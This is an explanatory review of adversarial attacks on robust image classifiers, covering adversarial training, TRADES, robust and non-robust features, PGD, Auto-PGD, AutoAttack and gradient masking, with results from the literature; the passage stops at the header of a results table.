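# Adversarial attacks on robust image classifiers and what they show about the features those classifiers use

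## Image classifiers, perturbation budgets and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes, misclassifies it. The change is usually small and often too small for a person to notice. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way misclassify nearly all such images, and since about 2013 researchers have worked on both stronger attacks and networks that withstand them. The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Networks trained this way still fail under attack, but less often. Fooling them takes larger changes, which often resemble parts of objects from another class. Many researchers therefore treat these changes as evidence of which features a robust network uses. The strength of that evidence depends on how the classifier works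 and on what counts as a small change.

### From pixels to a class

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to between 0 and 1. ImageNet, the other common dataset, has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

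In the notation of Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field, a neural-network classifier is a function f with a large set of adjustable numbers θ, its weights. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which computes its output from the outputs of earlier layers. The last layer produces one number per class. These numbers are the logits, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

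$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_c \exp(z_c)}$$

Here z_k is the logit of class k. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. If a three-class network gives an image the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the network predicts cat.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.4 if the image shows a cat and about 2.4 if it shows a frog. Ordinary training computes how the loss would change with each weight, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times over the whole training set.

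The input gradient is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. On CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. The gradient of a single logit can be used instead. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains that the input gradient, displayed as an image, highlights the pixels that affect the prediction most strongly.

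The input gradient also accounts for much of this vulnerability. For a small change δ to the image, the change in loss is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the gradient entry times the change in that value. Under this approximation, an attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the loss most by moving every value by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Each contribution may be tiny, but all 3,072 raise the loss, whereas the contributions from random noise mostly cancel. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that most networks in practical use tolerate a great deal of random noise, although a tiny change in the right direction alters the prediction for virtually any image.

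### How large a change counts as small

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, written ε, and a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between two images.

On CIFAR-10 the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 8. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. On ImageNet the usual budget is 4/255, which would keep the same value between 116 and 124. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change every value in the image by the full amount.

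An ℓ2 budget is shared across all the values in an image. With a budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, an attack could change a single value by half of its full range, or all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Changing every value by 8/255 would produce an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7 from the original. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the size of the image.

Both norms are proxies for a condition that is harder to define, that the change preserves the picture's content. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), whose version of adversarial training became the standard one, uses the ℓ∞ limit to capture perceptual similarity and leaves better measures to future research. The paper also points out that this proxy fails completely when an attack may move every value by more than half of the full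 range, because the attack can then turn any picture into the same uniform grey and no classifier could recover the class. Budgets of 8/255 are far below that point, but the definition of the norm does not ensure that the true class survives every change within the budget.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows. Mądry and colleagues write the objective as

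$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where x is an image, y its correct label, L the loss and E the average over the data. The formula describes two nested loops. The inner one is an attack: with the weights frozen, it searches the budget around one training image for the change δ that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer one is ordinary training, except that the network receives the attacked image together with the original, correct label. After each update of the weights the old perturbations are out of date, so the inner search has to start again.

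For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran the inner search of adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the input gradient and brings the image back within the perturbation budget after each step. They used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The trained network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% of test images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training.

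If the inner search always found the worst case, a low value of this objective would guarantee that no change within the budget could fool the network on the images in question. In practice the search is approximate, and its quality matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at these budgets, the network adapted to the narrow set of images that this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD also failed, predicting one fixed class for every image, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with the now common ten-step inner attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

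A widely used variant, TRADES, separates two things that the min-max objective runs together. An attacked image can end up in the wrong class because the network already got the unaltered image wrong, or because the network got it right but the boundary between two classes passes within ε of it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that the robust error is exactly the sum of these two shares, and they give each its own term in the loss:

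$$L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} L(f(x),\,f(x'))$$

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the unaltered image x and its perturbed version x′, regardless of the correct label. In practice, according to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), this difference is a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The inner attack therefore looks for the perturbed image that changes the prediction most, which may not be the one with the highest loss against the label.

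The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Two robust networks can thus balance clean and robust accuracy quite differently, and attacks on them may look different. Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES loss with a weight of 5 for a network that set a new record for CIFAR-10 in 2024.

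### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Why should robustness cost accuracy at all? One influential answer is that some of the patterns that help a network to classify ordinary images are also easy to tamper with. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this precise. They take the case of two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and call any function f from images to numbers a feature, rescaled so that over the data it has mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

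$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

that is, if its value tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the correlation survives the worst change δ in the allowed set Δ(x):

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label.

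Suppose the task is to tell airplanes from dogs. Airplanes usually appear against the sky, so the average blueness of the picture is a useful feature. If the two classes differ in average blueness by 50 steps out of 255, an attack with a budget of 8 steps cannot close the gap, so the feature is also robust. Now suppose the classes also differ, by 2 steps on average, in a faint fine-grained pattern across all the pixels. Summed over thousands of values, the pattern may predict the class very well. But an attack with a budget of 8 steps can replace it with the other class's pattern without visibly changing the picture, so this feature is useful but non-robust.

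Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial classification problem in which clean and robust accuracy can be calculated. One input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of a large number d of further inputs is shifted towards the label by a tiny amount η, with added noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages the weak inputs and ignores the strong one is right more than 99% of the time. If an attack shifts every input by 0.06 towards the wrong label, that classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time, although the strong input has hardly changed. They prove that in this setting, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19% at that perturbation budget. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak inputs and has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

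*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula for the robust usefulness of linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values with weights a. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, robust usefulness equals ordinary usefulness minus ε‖a‖₁/σ, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over real images. A feature is fragile when it draws on many pixels but varies little from one natural image to the next.

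The formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature has a known weakness. Goh's note shows that combining a robust, useful feature with a non-robust one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the part that predicts the label is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous, arguing that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the actual data and differs only elsewhere. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition does not exactly match the intuitive idea, and they base their claim on experiments in which new networks learn from perturbed images. The terms are still useful vocabulary, but they are not enough to determine which features a given network has learned.

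### From a successful attack to a feature

In the same framework, a classifier predicts a class from a weighted sum of its features. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer, and the logits are weighted sums of them. So if an attack changes the predicted class, at least one feature with a non-zero weight must have changed. Most work on attacked robust networks therefore treats the changes that a successful attack makes to an image as evidence about the network's features. If an attack has to draw pointed ears on a dog to get it classified as a cat, the network presumably uses ears, or something that looks like them, to recognise cats.

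A classifier can be sensitive to a pattern without relying on it for accuracy on real images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics of the features paper. In their example, a classifier gives a large weight to a quantity that does not help predict the class of new natural images. A small change to that quantity flips the prediction, so the attack exposes a quirk of that one trained network. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such cases exist and claim only that useful non-robust features account for part of the vulnerability.

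Nakkiran showed that one can deliberately construct adversarial perturbations that fool one network but rarely transfer to others. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten more from different random starting weights. His attack then searched for perturbations that pushed the target towards a chosen wrong class while keeping the other ten on the correct one. Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the target 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. But on a freshly trained network, the PGD images produced the chosen wrong class 52.1% of the time and the new ones only 0.8%. Unlike PGD, the new attack therefore used almost none of the patterns that other networks share.

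He also built a dataset with no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule separates the classes under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 of these images and memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Anyone who inferred the network's features from those changes would be describing side effects of memorising the wrong labels.

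Nakkiran's experiments used standard networks. Robust networks probably have fewer quirks of this kind, because adversarial training penalises any sensitivity that the inner attack can find within the budget, whether or not the pattern behind it is useful. But the training objective does not guarantee that they will, especially for changes larger than the training budget or for the many test images on which robust networks still fail.

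An attack also changes whatever most easily alters the prediction under the chosen norm, which may not be the feature that matters most. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the robust classifier uses only the strong input, and flipping that input's sign takes an ℓ∞ change of at least 1. All smaller attacks fail, and their failure doesn't show which input the classifier depends on. Showing that requires an attack that can make a change as large as the feature itself.

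## Searching for a perturbation within a fixed budget

Even a small perturbation budget allows far more images than anyone could test one by one, so an attack has to search. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number values, which allows up to 17^3072 combinations, a number with 3,780 digits. If the search finds a misclassified image, anyone can confirm the error by running the network on it. If it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. For the same reason, when an attack fails to exploit a pattern, the network may ignore that pattern or the search may have missed it.

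Most attacks on robust networks are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights and can compute its input gradients. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

### One gradient step, then many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It computes the input gradient once, at the unaltered image, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

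$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so with a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 if its entry is positive and 92 if it is negative. This step is optimal only while the linear approximation of the loss holds. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that raises the loss near the original image may lower it farther away.

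PGD deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size, S is the set of allowed changes, and Π is the projection, which replaces any value outside the budget with the nearest allowed one. Take the same pixel, with a value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. Its allowed range is 92 to 108. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, so suppose that this pixel starts at 97. While its gradient entry stays positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The sixth step would take it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. By then the other 3,071 values have moved as well, and the gradient entry for this pixel may have turned negative, in which case the seventh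 step takes the value to 106.

Under an ℓ2 budget, PGD steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. If the resulting perturbation exceeds the budget, the projection multiplies every entry by the same factor, which leaves the pattern unchanged. For example, if the budget is 0.5 and the perturbation has length 0.8, the factor is 0.625.

Because the search can stall, researchers often repeat it from several random starting points and count an image as robust only if every run fails. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were much lower on adversarially trained networks than on standard ones. But the final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees,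 so many different perturbations raise the loss by almost the same amount. A single adversarial image shows only one of many ways to fool the network, so inferring features from such images requires comparing several runs.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered losses that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has roughly held for networks trained by their method, on which later attacks lower robust accuracy by a few percentage points, but it has failed badly for many other defences.

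Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of these failures to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few iterations. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget (16 in the example above), which is enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. It then decides at set checkpoints whether to halve the step. In a run of 100 iterations, these are iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

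At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step was not halved at that checkpoint. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. The large early steps explore the whole region the budget allows, and the smaller later steps refine the best image. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

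On 43 networks designed to resist ℓ∞ attacks, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD that differed in step size and in whether they used momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average gain was modest. Robust accuracy was 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the most reliable version of PGD. Changing the loss made a larger difference. With Croce and Hein's own loss, the averages fell to 48.5% and 50.5%.

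### Why the loss matters

An attacker wants a wrong prediction, and the cross-entropy loss is only a stand-in for that goal. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where y is the correct class, z_i is the logit of class i and p_i its probability. Suppose a three-class network gives the correct class a logit of 10 and the other two classes 7 and 4. The probabilities are about 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, so the three logit gradients enter with weights of about −0.05, 0.047 and 0.002. These weights are small but usable, because the sign function discards their scale.

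Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes them from 10, 7 and 4 to 1,000, 700 and 400. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every image, so the network makes the same predictions and has the same adversarial examples. But the probability of the correct class now differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹³⁰, and the single-precision numbers normally used in networks cannot represent positive values smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore rounds every weight in the gradient to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD moves no pixels and counts the image as robust whether or not it has an adversarial example.

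Croce and Hein found a ResNet-18 for which nearly all entries of the cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero. It classified 81.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and even Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. The full set of attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.2%.

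An older alternative is the margin loss of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest other logit. In the example it is 7 − 10 = −3, and it turns positive as soon as the network errs. But it grows with the logits, to −300 after the multiplication, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still mislead an attack. Croce and Hein therefore divide by a second difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

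$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_r is the highest logit of any wrong class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits overall. For the logits 10, 7 and 4 it equals (7 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. For 1,000, 700 and 400 it equals −300/600, again −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either. On correctly classified images the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it increases as the runner-up catches up with the correct class while the third class lags behind. An attack that moved the logits to 9, 8.5 and 4 would raise it to −0.1.

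Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. For targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong class t, they replace the runner-up's logit with z_t. If t were the third-ranked class, the loss would be −1 everywhere and have no gradient, so they also replace the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth.

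### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into an ensemble called AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

- **Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss** is untargeted and runs once for 100 iterations. Raising this loss lowers the network's confidence in the correct class, which also helps against defences that include random elements.
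- **Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss** runs 100 iterations towards each of nine wrong classes, those with the highest logits on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes.
- **Targeted FAB** (fast adaptive boundary) looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the attack succeeds if that perturbation fits within the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat. It needs gradients of the logits but no loss function, so a badly scaled loss cannot stall it.
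- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square patches of the image, looks at the resulting scores, and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Targeting specific classes helps on networks whose loss surface misleads an untargeted search. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version of DLR Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. Targeting also makes FAB practical on datasets with many classes, because the untargeted version needs a separate gradient for every class at every step.

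Croce and Hein's results on three CIFAR-10 networks illustrate why they combined different kinds of search. The figures are the percentages of test images that each network still classified correctly at a budget of about 8/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
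| Network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |
| Network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. On the second network, the cross-entropy attack fails on almost every input, although the other attacks change all of the network's predictions. On the third, FAB achieves nothing and Square Attack does best, because the gradient at any input gives little information about how the network behaves a short distance away. Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss is the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network. The cross-entropy version falls as much as 89 points behind.

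Croce and Hein ran their AutoAttack ensemble on 49 published networks without random elements. The robust accuracy they measured was lower than the published figure in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence but did not claim that it finds the strongest possible attack. It is still a common benchmark, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to the fixed settings, the automatic convergence checks and the variety of attacks.

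Results from AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, are comparable only if researchers run the same version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, one of the attacks, and cut the number of iterations from 100 to 40. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the corresponding entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the full ensemble.

### Stronger single attacks

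AutoAttack is slow, and much recent work tries to match it with a single attack. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the probability-margin attack, which measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{pm} = p_{max} - p_y$$

Here p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. For the logits 10, 7 and 4, the loss is 0.047 − 0.950, or about −0.90. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one pushing the image away from the correct class and the other pulling it towards the leading wrong class. Far from the decision boundary, the other classes also affect the gradient's direction. Their influence shrinks to zero as p_max approaches p_y, so the search concentrates on raising the leading wrong class above the correct one.

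The attack has two stages, a structure that Xie and colleagues took from an earlier attack called Margin Decomposition. It follows only one term of the loss, either p_max or −p_y, for the first 25 of 100 steps, then follows the difference, p_max − p_y, for the remaining 75. Separating the terms addresses cases where one term's gradient dominates the other and drives the search in a poor direction, a failure that Talluri (2026) describes as imbalanced gradients in *AUTO-ART*, a review of evaluation methods. In each stage, the step size falls smoothly from twice the budget to nearly zero.

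Xie and colleagues tested the attack on 29 of the highest-ranked adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. Changing only the loss in ordinary PGD lowered measured robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points compared with the best earlier loss. The gains were largest on ImageNet, where the many classes give an attack more directions to choose from. The complete two-stage attack beat every other single attack they ran, but by at most 0.22 points.

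The single attack is slightly weaker than AutoAttack on most networks, with robust accuracy at most 0.4 points higher. Xie and colleagues write that it surpasses AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but in their results it wins narrowly on two and ties on the third. It is much faster, taking 718 seconds on one ImageNet network, a Swin-B, compared with 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack. Combining it with targeted Auto-PGD gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

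They also ran 17 attacks together on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. On nine of them, this lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points compared with AutoAttack. The tenth, a system that mixes the outputs of different classifiers, lost almost a full point. So for ordinary adversarially trained networks, the known attacks have converged on nearly the same robust accuracy. A stronger attack could still exist, since all of these build on similar ideas, but the result makes a large hidden weakness within the budget less likely.

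The gradient of the probability-margin loss, like that of cross-entropy, can vanish when logits are extreme. With logits of 1,000, 700 and 400, the loss equals −1 to the limit of precision and its gradient is zero. Its results on well-behaved networks therefore don't make it safe to use as the only test of an unfamiliar defence. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes another loss, MIFPE, designed to limit such rounding errors. *SDM* (2026) proposes a newer white-box attack.

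The choice of test images can matter more than the choice among these attacks. Xie and colleagues attacked the top five ImageNet networks on a million captioned photographs from the web and measured how often the networks kept their original predictions. The rate was above 59% on ImageNet's own test images and below 19% on the web images. Many web photographs probably do not show any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes clearly, so the original predictions may have been weak.

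### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a classifier appear robust because its gradients mislead the attack, even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. It can be caused by the oversized logits described above, abrupt jumps in the network's output, random elements, or a loss surface so jagged that the local slope gives no useful direction. The problem became widely known in 2018, when, as Talluri recounts, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

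Some symptoms are easy to check. A white-box attack has more information than a black-box one, so it should succeed at least as often, and running more iterations should never make a network look more robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies both checks to its own networks. 100-step PGD lowers their accuracy further than 20-step PGD or FGSM, and the black-box Square Attack is the weakest part of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein found a third symptom when they compared step sizes. On some defences, the best PGD attack used a step of twice the budget, and with steps that large PGD behaves more like random search than gradient ascent.

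Adversarial training can produce masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* found them in networks trained with one-step attacks at a budget of 16/255, and occasionally at 8/255.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) explains that one-step training is unstable at the smaller budget and sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly comes to rely on gradient masking. Signs of masking also appeared in two published variants of adversarial training, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, and Croce and Hein's figures are consistent with this. Feature Scatter had a published robust accuracy of 60.6%. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left it at 64.4% and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, at 59.1%, although the gradient-based attack should normally lower accuracy more. All four attacks together reduced it to 36.6%. Adversarial Interpolation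 fell from 68.7% to 36.5%.

A plateau in robust accuracy as an attack takes more steps is weak evidence that a model's gradients are sound, because it shows only that this particular search has stopped improving. If the gradient were exactly zero, accuracy would also be the same after one step and after a thousand. *MemLoss* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 52.23% after 40 steps of PGD and 52.10% after both 500 and 1,000 steps, and takes this plateau as a sign that its gradients are sound. The AutoAttack results in the same paper are better evidence, because they include a search without gradients.

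A weak result from a gradient-free attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust either, because a defence can distort the scores those attacks rely on. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes a defence that does this deliberately, shifting the direction an attacker would estimate from the scores. Averaging over many queries cancels random noise but doesn't remove this fixed shift.

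Some tools, such as the package Indicators of Attack Failure, check a gradient attack for known faults as it runs, instead of examining only its result. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this package in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* to study whether larger networks are more or less robust. Earlier studies had disagreed, and most had relied on PGD without checking whether it worked. Gupta and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust and that none of the known faults explained this.

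Even adversarial training with the TRADES loss can mask gradients. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings except for the random seed. One network had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, lower than any of the gradient attacks did.

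How often this happened depended strongly on the settings. Li and colleagues trained ten networks per setting and flagged a run when its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The most influential setting was the weight 1/λ on the second term of the TRADES loss. With a weight of 1, they flagged all ten runs at every batch size (the number of images per weight update) they tried. With a weight of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, they flagged ten runs at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With a weight of 6, they flagged at most one run in ten. Large learning rates also raised the risk, and so did more classes, which made CIFAR-100 more prone to the problem than CIFAR-10.

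Li and colleagues trace the cause to this second term, in which the inner attack widens the gap between two predictions and training then narrows it. They suggest that the network can overfit to this attack and reach a state where the gradients no longer lead to large differences, even though such differences exist. In the unstable runs, accuracy was sometimes higher on attacked training images than on unaltered ones, which should not happen if the attack works.

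To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues compute the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It uses the gradient where the attack stopped to estimate how much more the loss could rise within the budget. Suppose a pixel has an upper limit of 108 and a positive gradient entry. If the attack left it at 108, it contributes nothing, because it cannot go higher. If the attack left it at 104, it contributes 4 times its gradient entry. A total near zero across all pixels means the attack has converged, and the total rose sharply in the unstable runs. Some runs recovered without intervention. For the others, Li and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC crosses a threshold.

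These results matter when choosing a robust network to study its features. Researchers often train for many epochs (passes over the data) and keep the version with the highest accuracy under a short PGD attack. This rule favours masked networks. An attack on such a network may stall early, and the resulting image then depends more on where the search stopped than on what the network responds to.

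### Attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed ensemble of attacks will not work well against every defence. The network with abrupt jumps in the table above still had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack alone reduced its accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images when Croce and Hein used ten random starts and 10,000 queries instead of one start and 5,000. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of how the defence works to get around it. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist for evaluating defences includes using adaptive attacks, using diverse attacks and checking that the attacks have converged.

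Defences often include random elements. If a defence adds fresh noise to each image, the gradient from one run may not help on the next. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and let Square Attack keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a new random draw can undo the error. On each of nine randomised defences, the adapted ensemble gave a lower accuracy than the published figure, by more than 10 points in seven cases. The accuracy of one defence that includes adversarial training fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

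Other defences process the image before classification with a step that has no usable gradient. An attacker can replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) combines this approximation with averaging to test its own defence, which detects faulty objects in photographs. On one dataset, the adapted attack lowered the detection score to 67.1 and ordinary PGD lowered it to 76.2, where 50 is chance. On another, the adapted attack was slightly weaker, with a score of 62.5 compared with 61.8 for PGD. An adapted attack is therefore best used alongside the standard ones.

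Gradients can also be calculated incorrectly. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. According to Talluri, earlier evaluations computed gradients through the generator incorrectly and used too few of its random draws. Once Kassis and colleagues corrected both problems, the apparent robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several cleaned images. Adapted attacks also broke *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a 2024 defence that had looked robust in its original tests.

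## Attack results on standard and adversarially trained networks

Papers usually report AutoAttack results at one perturbation budget. Repeating an attack at several budgets shows how quickly a network's accuracy falls as the allowed change grows, and this rate differs greatly between standard and robust networks.

### Robust accuracy as the budget grows

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and a pair of ResNet-18 networks on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They trained one network in each pair normally and the other adversarially, against seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They then attacked all four networks with targeted PGD, using 100 steps, each a tenth of the budget. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still classified correctly. A dash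 marks a figure they did not publish.

| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
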